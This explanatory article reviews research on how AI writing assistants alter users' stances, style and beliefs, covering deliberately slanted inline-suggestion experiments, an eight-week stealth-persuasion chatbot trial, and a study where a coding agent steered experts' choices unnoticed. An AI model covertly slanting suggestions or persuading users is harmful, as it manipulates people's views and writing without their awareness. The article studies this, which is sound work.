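# How AI writing assistants change users' work without their noticing

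## What kinds of influence are at issue, and how are they measured?

An AI writing assistant is a tool that suggests, drafts or edits text for a person who will present the result as their own. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, but many people use the same technology inside software they already had. According to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), 61% of people who use Microsoft's Copilot reach it through products such as Word, Excel or Teams. Researchers have begun to study what these assistants change beyond what the writer intended, and whether anyone notices.

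### Forms of help, and how a model writes

Writing assistants commonly help in three ways. With inline suggestions, the assistant proposes text at the cursor while the person types, and the person can accept it with a keystroke. In drafting from notes, the person supplies a position or some bullet points and the assistant writes the text. In rewriting, the person asks the assistant to improve, shorten or correct a finished draft.

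In practice, people use writing assistants in different ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave people a chatbot and an essay to write. Some asked it for ideas, some wrote an opening paragraph and let it finish, some wanted only a critique, and some had it write the whole essay. The amount of text suggested at once also seems to matter. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that paragraph-level suggestions improved writing quality and made people more productive, but left writers less satisfied and feeling less ownership of the text. Sentence-level suggestions did not improve quality in that earlier work.

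A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two stages. The model first learns only to predict the next word, and developers then train it to give good responses. An important part of the second stage is preference tuning, in which people compare or score answers, a separate model learns to predict those scores, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

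Neither training stage involves the person who later asks for help. Someone who wants a clearer version of a complaint to a landlord will get wording that suits such complaints and that raters would generally have liked. Only the prompt they type connects the result to what they think, and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open based on its training.

### How many people write this way

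YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 17% of US adults now write with AI at least once a week, up from 12% the August before, while the share who never do fell from 60% to 51%. The totals depend a good deal on the question asked. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, 41% said they used AI to help them write at least rarely, but only 24% said they had ever used it to draft or proofread anything. Some people probably count research and brainstorming as help with writing, which would explain the gap, since about half of those who write with AI said they use it for each. Of that same group, 45% had used it to reword sentences or phrases, 38% to write parts of a document, 32% to revise whole documents, and 14% to write whole documents that they sent unedited.

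These numbers go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Ipsos found that half of US adults had used an AI service in the past week, and that 59% of AI users had used one for writing or editing text. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that by August the share of adults using AI at least six days a week had risen from 8% to 19%, though that covers every kind of use.

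Researchers can use logs to measure usage without relying on people's memories. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, ran an automated classifier over about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. In mid-2025, writing made up 24% of all messages and about 40% of work-related ones. Its share of all messages had fallen from 36% a year earlier, but total traffic had grown nearly sixfold, so the number of writing messages must have roughly quadrupled.

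In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they had supplied. These requests include translation and summaries, and the supplied text may be somebody else's, so the share in which users were polishing their own prose is smaller. Still, editing or critiquing supplied text was the most frequent of the five kinds of writing request.

More recent OpenAI data is consistent with this but doesn't include comparable percentages. *From asking to doing* (2026) counts more than a billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the leading uses. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials is still the most common use at work, though its share is shrinking. *Signals individual data* shows that writing was still more common in work messages than in other messages in September 2026. All of these figures leave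 out business accounts, so they understate use at work.

How people use an assistant's output matters as much as how often they ask for it, because whatever the assistant puts into a text has a good chance of staying there. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of employed adults in which workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That figure covers ten work tasks, and writing was only a part of them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and participants changed it only 23% of the time.

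### Four effects and two kinds of concealment

Suppose Ruth drafts a letter to her local newspaper saying that the council should close Mill Lane to through traffic this year. She asks an assistant to tidy the letter, and in the new version she urges the council to "consider closing" the lane.

The letter's stance is now weaker than Ruth's own. This is separate from any effect on her beliefs. She might become less sure that the lane should close even if she discards the new version, or she might send it without changing her mind. The assistant may also have altered her style, including her word choice, tone and sentence structure. It may have changed the factual content too, for instance by adding a traffic count she didn't supply.

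Researchers need different evidence for each kind of influence. They can find changes of stance, style and fact by comparing texts. Where these changes are systematic, they amount to distortion, meaning that the AI-assisted text conveys something different from what the writer's own text would have conveyed. Researchers can detect a change of belief only by asking the writer. They can measure homogenization, a fall in the differences between texts by different people, only across a collection of texts.

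Whether the writer notices a change is a separate question from whether the reader knows an assistant was used. Ruth might put "edited with ChatGPT" under her letter, so that the reader knows she had help, without having noticed the word "consider" herself. Or she could compare the versions line by line, decide that the softer wording will win over more councillors, and send it without mentioning the assistant. She would then be aware of the influence, but the reader would not know she had help. The two cases need different remedies, because a disclosure line doesn't help a writer notice a change she missed, and software that highlights every altered word for her doesn't inform the reader.

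### What would the person have written alone?

To say that an AI assistant influenced an essay is to say that the essay differs from what the same person would have written unaided. A bland or noncommittal essay is not enough to show this, because the writer might be noncommittal anyway. Since the unaided version does not exist, a study has to find a substitute for it.

One stand-in is a randomised control group. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 55 to a group that could use a chatbot and 45 to a group that could not. The groups should therefore have been alike on average in opinions, skill and everything else, so a difference between their essays that is too large to be chance comes from access to the tool.

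Random assignment protects only the comparison between the groups it created. The researchers also divided the 55 by how much they used the chatbot. They put 28 in a light-use group, for people who reported generating less than 40% of their text with it, and checked those reports against the transcripts. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the light and heavy users may have differed from the start. Somebody with no strong view about money might be more likely to let the chatbot write the essay, and a neutral essay would then reflect the writer's views rather than the tool's influence. The paper's main finding on stance concerns the heavy users, so it is weaker evidence than "randomised controlled trial" suggests.

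Drafts from before ChatGPT can also stand in for what people would write without AI. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three commercial models the same first drafts and comments, with instructions ranging from a general revision to a grammar check, and compared the results with the students' own second drafts. Hardly anyone had such tools in 2021, so AI is unlikely to have influenced the students' revisions. But the students never saw the models' versions and couldn't reject them, so the comparison shows how models change a text, not how many of those changes a writer would accept.

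Röttger and colleagues had each person write both with and without AI, so each writer served as their own control. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each took three political propositions, rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then received the rating, the bullets or the paragraph and produced its own version, which the writer could edit. Because everyone had worked out their opinion before seeing any AI text, the design cannot measure what happens when a person starts from the assistant's draft and does the thinking afterwards. My guess is that influence is larger in that case.

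The baseline is also hard to interpret, because unaided text is not always good evidence of what its writer thinks. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph had. If they were right, some of the measured difference is a correction of clumsy writing.

### The measures

The simplest way to compare two sets of texts is to have people rate them. Readers score each text without knowing whether its writer had AI help, so their feelings about AI cannot bias the ratings. Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 such readers rate paragraphs on 29 attributes, such as the writer's apparent confidence and likely income. Across the 20 attributes scored from 0 to 100, readers' ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's own numerical rating, and by 4.8 points when it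 had the full paragraph to rewrite.

Whether a shift of that size is large depends on how much texts vary anyway. The standardised effect size, d, takes this into account:

d = (average with help − average without help) ÷ standard deviation

Readers in the same study judged AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of scores around their average, was 24.1 for unaided paragraphs. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a d of about 0.3. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's usual benchmarks, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

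Values of d from different studies may not be comparable. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in 300 personal narratives before and after three models rewrote them. When asked simply to improve the text, the models produced a d above 0.8 for 59% of the combinations of feature and model. For before-and-after pairs like these, researchers sometimes divide the average change by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of the texts. If every rewrite removes about the same number of contractions, the changes hardly vary, and d can be very large for a shift that a reader would barely notice.

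For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an essay stays neutral, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of unaided essays are neutral, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25; if 40% of assisted essays are, the odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.7, although the share of neutral essays has only doubled. Odds ratios for ordered categories, such as level of education, can also be mistaken for changes in share. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more educated, with an odds ratio of 5.3. If 30% of readers had placed an unaided writer above some level of schooling, that ratio would mean roughly 69% did so with AI help, which is little more than twice as many readers rather than five times as many.

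Semantic similarity needs no readers. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts close in meaning point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a simplified example with only two numbers per text, a draft is (3, 4) and its revision is (4, 3). The products sum to 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A text at (4, −3) would score 0 against the draft, because the products sum to 12 − 12 = 0, so by this measure the two texts have nothing in common.

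Researchers can use the similarity score to compare a draft with its revision, which shows how much the text changed, or to compare texts by different people, where a rise in average similarity is a sign of homogenization. The score reflects a text's topic better than its position, so a letter for closing Mill Lane and a letter against it may score as very similar.

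## Do slanted suggestions change what people argue and believe?

To test whether an assistant can change a writer's position, researchers have mostly used slanted assistants, which they instruct to favour one side of an issue. A strong slant makes an effect easier to detect, and knowing the slant lets researchers predict the direction of the effect. If the suggestions influence writers, both their essays and the opinions they report afterwards should lean towards the assistant's side.

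### The social media experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that started this line of research. The researchers asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an inline assistant running on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, which suggested how to continue their text when they paused for about a second and a half. The researchers set the assistant to favour social media for half of this group and to criticise it for the other half.

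To slant the suggestions, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text. This was not enough, because a language model tends to continue in the direction the text is already going, and a participant who argued strongly for one side soon got suggestions for that side. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. In a sample they checked, 86% of the full sentences suggested took the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

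A separate group of 500 people then judged whether each of the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts said that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Unaided writers called it good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The favourable assistant raised the odds of a favourable sentence by a factor of 2.04, which implies that about 44% of sentences written with it were favourable. The critical assistant doubled the odds of a critical sentence, which implies that about 55% were critical.

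Later in the same session, participants answered a survey question on whether social media is, overall, good for society. In the unaided group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, a standardised difference (d) of 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers the other way, with a d of 0.19. The effect on the posts themselves was larger, with a d of about 0.5. Beliefs therefore moved less than half as far as the writing did, and anyone judging the writers' opinions from their posts would have overestimated the change.

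Convenience might explain some of this. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, which gave them a reason to accept whatever the assistant suggested. But they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues also found that the assistant shifted opinion more among fast writers than slow ones, but that the shift among slow writers was still considerable. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the average moved by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write the five sentences required.

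This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose how long to spend, and the assistant affected that choice. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the logs of 1,291 of these sessions and found that assisted writers took about 250 seconds on average and unaided writers 269. The slow writers in one group may therefore be different kinds of people from the slow writers in the other. The survey is better evidence against convenience as the explanation, because answering a later question differently doesn't save time the way accepting a suggestion does.

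The study has no record of participants' opinions before they wrote, which is a weakness. The researchers left this out deliberately, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed beforehand. These recollections leaned towards the assistant's side by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed that much at the start, so some people had probably adjusted their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one.

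### Opinions measured weeks earlier

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied this question in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some received inline suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then completed a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, the views of people who had used the slanted assistant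 were nearly half a point closer to its position than those of the unaided group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some of these topics and liberal on others. Participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its position, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the slant did not change the size of the shift.

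This design is stronger than the 2023 one. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and few people would feel bound by a survey answer they gave weeks earlier. Because the slant ran in both political directions, a general tendency to become more liberal or more conservative while writing can't explain the result. Opinions on topics like the death penalty are also harder to change, whereas Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because they expected few people to have entrenched views about it.

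### How writing could change a belief

Slanted suggestions may influence writers partly by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of. One of the 19 people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed about writing with a slanted assistant said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without it. But reading the same arguments in a list had less effect than writing with the suggestions, and an earlier preprint of the 2026 study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

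That conclusion is probably right, but the test is imperfect. It's easy to skim a list and forget most of it before starting to write. An inline suggestion appears when the writer is looking for something to say, and it follows on from what they have just typed. Some of its advantage over the list may come from delivering the same information better. Jakesch and colleagues also argue against information as the explanation because their participants' posts leaned towards the assistant from the first sentence and stayed about equally slanted throughout, whereas persuasion by argument ought to build up. This argument seems weak, since the first sentence could already include text from the assistant and so is poor evidence of what the writer had come to believe by then.

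The other explanations concern the act of writing. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people who lack a firm attitude work out what they think partly from what they do. Someone who has just approved a paragraph praising standardised tests may conclude that they support such tests. According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, people who write something they disagree with feel an unpleasant inconsistency, and changing their minds is a way to get rid of it.

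Psychologists have tested the dissonance account for decades by having people write essays against their own views. The theory predicts that this changes attitudes mainly when people feel they chose to write. If they were ordered to, they can attribute the essay to the order and have little inconsistency to resolve. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction in 39 laboratories that recruited 4,898 people. Students had up to five minutes to write arguments for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, and were told that a university committee would use them. Experimenters reminded some students that taking part was voluntary and simply told others to begin.

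The students who got the reminder did feel freer to refuse, but their attitudes afterwards were practically the same as those of the others (d = −0.03). The 1983 experiment on which the team modelled its study had found d = 2.40, with ten people in each group. Arguing against their own view did affect students' attitudes, which differed afterwards from those of students who had written on a neutral topic. In *When replication fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers et al. (2024) argue that the usual method for studying dissonance is unreliable and point to the small samples in much of the earlier work.

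That experiment didn't involve AI, but it helps explain how writing can change attitudes. Writing one-sided arguments seems to be enough to shift a person's attitude, even when they were told to write them. This is evidence against the dissonance explanation. It also weakens the self-perception explanation, because an essay you were told to write is poor evidence of what you think.

A fourth explanation, biased scanning, fits better. Writing in favour of a position makes people search their memory for points that support it, and those points then come to mind more easily when someone asks their opinion. This doesn't require free choice or discomfort. One interviewee in *Reactive Writers* came close to describing it, saying of the critical suggestions that "I started thinking less about the pros". Another had meant to focus on the benefits of social media but kept accepting suggested criticisms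 because they "weren't wrong".

The logs give some support to this. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and staying in touch with family. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that it appeared anywhere in their post were about four times as high. The odds that they wrote about it in text they hadn't accepted from the assistant were 1.65 times as high. This analysis is correlational, and the writer's choice of topic could have influenced the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the person had typed. Someone already starting to write about addiction would have received suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People given the critical assistant did write more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, but that comparison includes the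 text they accepted from it.

In the standardised testing experiment, roughly 30% of the people with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes the same pattern across the study's topics. Self-perception and dissonance explain this shift less easily because these people had approved none of the assistant's text, although they could still have put its points in their own words. New information and biased scanning require only that they read the suggestions.

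The strength of this evidence depends on who refused the suggestions. These people selected themselves, as the light and heavy chatbot users did in the experiment on money and happiness, and their counterparts in the control group can't be identified because nobody there had a suggestion to refuse. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, the refusers would have included more opponents of testing to begin with, which would hide a shift toward supporting it. But a convinced supporter of testing who typed quickly and rarely paused might also have accepted nothing, and would then be mistaken for someone the assistant had persuaded. The second experiment allows people to be compared with their own earlier answers, which solves much of this problem. However, people who refuse suggestions may also be more or less likely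 to change their minds, and the comparison doesn't account for that.

Some evidence also suggests that opinions shift because people are exposed to arguments, rather than because of anything special about writing. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which people debated political questions with an AI partner. Participants who argued for their own side moderated their opinions more than those who argued for the opposite side, and the researchers attributed this partly to hearing the AI's arguments. They had expected arguing for the opposite side to moderate opinions, because participants would persuade themselves. Their comparisons with people who wrote without AI had limited statistical power, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

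Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism. On present evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of new arguments and a one-sided search for more, and dissonance seems the least likely.

### Would it happen outside an experiment?

Four of the six researchers behind the 2026 study had also worked on the 2023 one, so the evidence that slanted writing assistants change beliefs comes largely from one group of collaborators. Other researchers have confirmed that slanted assistants change text. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) gave 123 university students a short biography and asked them to write a career plan for the person in it. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used a chatbot instructed to disregard gender stereotypes,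 and some used one instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

A classifier then measured the share of sentences that presented the person as independent, goal-directed or successful. When students worked alone, this share was about 12 percentage points higher in the plans for men. The gap was 24 points with the slanted chatbot and 3 with the neutral one. There were only around 20 essays for each combination of gender and chatbot. The researchers also measured only the essays, so the students' own views about men and women may not have changed.

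Hossain and colleagues discuss two other studies that help show when suggestions influence writing. In 2023, Wambsganss and colleagues found no gender bias in peer reviews that students wrote with an AI assistant, but the assistant's suggestions had shown no measurable bias either, so there was none to pass on. In 2026, Baumler and Daumé found that people writing stories with a predictive-text tool kept to stereotypes even when the single words it suggested went against them. Suggestions may reinforce a familiar assumption more easily than they overturn one, at least when they are only one word long.

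All of this evidence comes from assistants that were deliberately given a strong slant. Jakesch and colleagues did this to find out what such a tool could do, and they expected most commercial models to be less definitely slanted. Their participants were also paid to write about a subject the researchers had picked, in a discussion with nothing at stake. Such participants may care less about what they say than someone writing to a newspaper. They may also try to produce the result the researchers seem to want, although only about 14% guessed that the study was about the assistant's effect on opinions.

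Both writing studies measured attitudes in the same session as the essay, so the best evidence on whether such shifts last comes from chatbots. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. At one point they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to take a positive view with some people and a balanced one with others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, not far below the slanted writing assistant's effect on the same subject in 2023. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.04, but it suggests that such an effect can fade considerably and still be present weeks later.

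In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against the views of a randomly chosen group of users on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It did this for eight weeks, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. In the final survey, which 2,566 people completed, this group's attitudes had moved only 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, compared with those of people who had used the normal version. A single open argument about basic income moved people who had been using the normal version by 0.36 standard deviations.

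Part of the reason is that the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never encountered it. But even among those who did receive the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Passing remarks in conversations about something else do not seem to persuade people much.

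The open argument moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about as far as the inline suggestions moved writers on standardised testing. The questions and samples were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But people writing an essay on testing, like people in an open argument, have the subject in front of them the whole time. If Ruth asks for help with a letter about Mill Lane, a slanted assistant doesn't have to wait for traffic to come up, so her case is closer to the writing experiments than to the eight-week trial. The trial is a better guide to how far a provider could move a whole population, because most people rarely write about any given political question. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which under 6% of US conversations in a week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues.

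## Why do writers miss the influence?

Most people who wrote with a slanted assistant did not think it had affected them. Suppose Ruth is writing a letter about Mill Lane, and her assistant's suggestions favour keeping it open to traffic. She may not notice the slant, or she may notice it and still believe it made no difference to her. She may also notice that her letter has come out milder than she intended and decide to leave it that way, in which case she hasn't missed the influence.

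### What participants noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked the people who had used their assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of writers noticed an imbalance when the suggestions supported their own view. When the suggestions contradicted their view, 30% noticed, and more than half still called them balanced. Of the writers whose view the suggestions supported, 84% also credited the assistant with expertise, and only 15% of those whose view was contradicted said it had none.

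The pattern reversed when the researchers asked writers whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of those whose view it supported said yes, compared with about 20% of those whose view it contradicted. So the writers who were more likely to see the slant were less likely to think it had affected them. Some of them were surely right, since this group had accepted fewer suggestions.

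Both questions were loosely worded. A person could find the suggestions one-sided but still reasonable, and it is easier to admit being inspired than being changed. The researchers also had to sort people by their skewed memories of their earlier beliefs, so some people whose views the assistant had changed were probably counted as having agreed with it from the start. This may partly explain why that group noticed so little.

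Denying an influence doesn't prove that someone missed it. The favourable assistant's effect on the survey answers could have come from only one person in ten changing their mind, so most of the people who said they were unaffected could have been right.

Dolan reports that most participants in the 2026 experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that most completely denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Yet the average shift on standardised testing was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If only a third of the participants had shifted, each would have had to move by nearly a point and a half, which is a lot for one short essay. It seems more likely that many of those who denied any influence had moved a little. Noticing the slant might not have helped them, since the researchers' warnings about it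 made no difference.

In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, suggests that writers miss the influence because using an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". It feels to them like expressing their own thoughts with some help.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own

Bhat and colleagues studied what happens when a suggestion appears. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed each one right afterwards while replaying the session on screen. The interviewer could stop the replay at any suggestion and ask what the person had been thinking. From the answers, the researchers developed a three-step account they call reactive writing.

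The influence starts when a writer pauses to think and the software shows a suggestion, usually within about two seconds. The suggestion appears at the cursor, so it is hard not to read. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one interviewee said. "I'm reading the sentence." The interviewee, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

After reading a suggestion, a writer only has to decide whether they agree with it, which takes less effort than working out what they think. Many interviewees accepted text simply because it didn't contradict anything they meant to say. Polished sentences also made the assistant seem well informed. One person read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing tab to accept later ones before reading to the end.

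In the last step, writers adapt the text. One interviewee accepted a sentence saying that overall, social media is good for society, but deleted "overall" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. They then added a personal experience to explain why they agreed with the assistant. The example and some of the wording were theirs, but the point had come from the assistant. Rejecting a suggestion could have a similar result. Two interviewees who disliked what they were shown argued against it, and so wrote about a subject the assistant had raised.

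Writers miss the influence because they make each decision themselves. One interviewee said the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had turned down some of its suggestions. They could refuse any idea, but they had no say in which ideas it offered. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, distinguishes the skill of recognising that a particular suggestion is wrong from that of noticing that your sense of the whole problem has shifted. A writer can be good at the first and bad at the second.

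Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from the 2023 experiment, and their results fit the first step. The 829 writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. They had suggestions on screen for around 110 seconds. From the pauses of the unaided writers, the researchers estimated that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. The assisted writers therefore spent at least 37 extra seconds not typing, probably because they were reading the suggestions.

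Evidence that the assistant supplied the ideas is less direct. Writers tended to cover the topics it suggested, but its suggestions were partly based on what they had already written. Some of the overlap may also come from the subject, since addiction is an obvious topic for a person or a language model writing about social media.

Neither explanation accounts for the differences between people randomly assigned different assistants. People with the favourable assistant devoted more of their posts to global connections and keeping up with friends and family. In the critical group, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text, and the writers typed about half of that text themselves. So besides pasting in the assistant's points, writers were either developing them or raising the same points themselves.

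Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal", and their account applies best to inline suggestions. Someone who asks for a rewrite of a finished draft has already done the thinking that a suggestion would interrupt, although they still have to judge text they didn't write.

### Remembering whose idea it was

Putting an assistant's idea into your own words also makes it harder to remember where the idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words each, half of them with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, the researchers showed them these sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether they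 had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is worse than tossing a coin, so people weren't just forgetting and guessing at random. They usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own if they had written the sentence themselves. The test showed them only the sentence, and 58% of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue. If a sentence sounded like them, they seem to have assumed that the idea was theirs too. Judging by style gives the right answer when the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence, so the 79.3% doesn't necessarily reflect good memory. Zindulka and colleagues used a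 statistical model of the answers to estimate that people truly remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised.

Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for ideas that came from the chatbot but that they had written up themselves, and it was nearly the same whether their answers were right or wrong.

People were worst at remembering the source of an AI idea they had put in their own words, which is also what the last step of reactive writing produces. This suggests that some writers who don't disclose an assistant's contribution are being honest, because by the time anyone asks, they believe the idea was theirs. Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals and courts may ask writers to declare such contributions months after the writing. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem for the main argument of a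 text. Forty short ideas on set problems are easy to mix up, and Ruth is more likely to remember whether closing Mill Lane was her idea.

### Defending a position you didn't choose

People can also fail to notice a change to a position they have already stated, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) demonstrated this by secretly reversing statements that people had already rated. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden from large-scale surveillance of email. As each person turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. When participants turned back to discuss their answers, the email statement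 read "permitted" instead of "forbidden", but their rating was unchanged.

Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversed statements, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had just said. People with more extreme ratings caught more of the changes, but nearly a third of the reversals went undetected even when the rating was a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general caught no more than anyone else.

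The effect may outlast the conversation. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that in earlier experiments, people came to like an option more after an experimenter secretly gave it to them in place of the one they had chosen.

This could plausibly happen with a rewritten draft. Ruth might read "consider closing", take it for her own wording, and argue for caution if a neighbour asked. But she has more reason to expect a change than Hall's participants had, because she asked for a rewrite and nobody expects a survey form to change its wording. She would probably also remember a letter she had composed better than a number she had circled. The experimenters also read each altered answer back to the participant, and some people may have found it easier to go along with it. Hall's experiment shows that people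 can sincerely defend a reversed opinion, but it doesn't measure how often writers do.

Choice blindness is also a reason to treat the 19 replay interviews cautiously, because people can be sincere but wrong when they explain their own decisions.

Expertise may do little to help people notice the influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial at Anthropic in which 50 specialists in causal inference (working out cause and effect from data) analysed a dataset and recommended a policy. They worked with an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs code, rather than a writing assistant. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and the researchers picked at random which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation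 as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

In *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, Wright (2026) emphasises how few of the specialists acknowledged the AI's role. This is weaker evidence that they were unaware of it than it sounds. People justifying a decision normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them, and a specialist persuaded by a sound argument would naturally repeat it. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake either. Still, a coin toss settled most of these decisions, and a reader of the specialists' explanations would rarely have guessed that an AI was involved.

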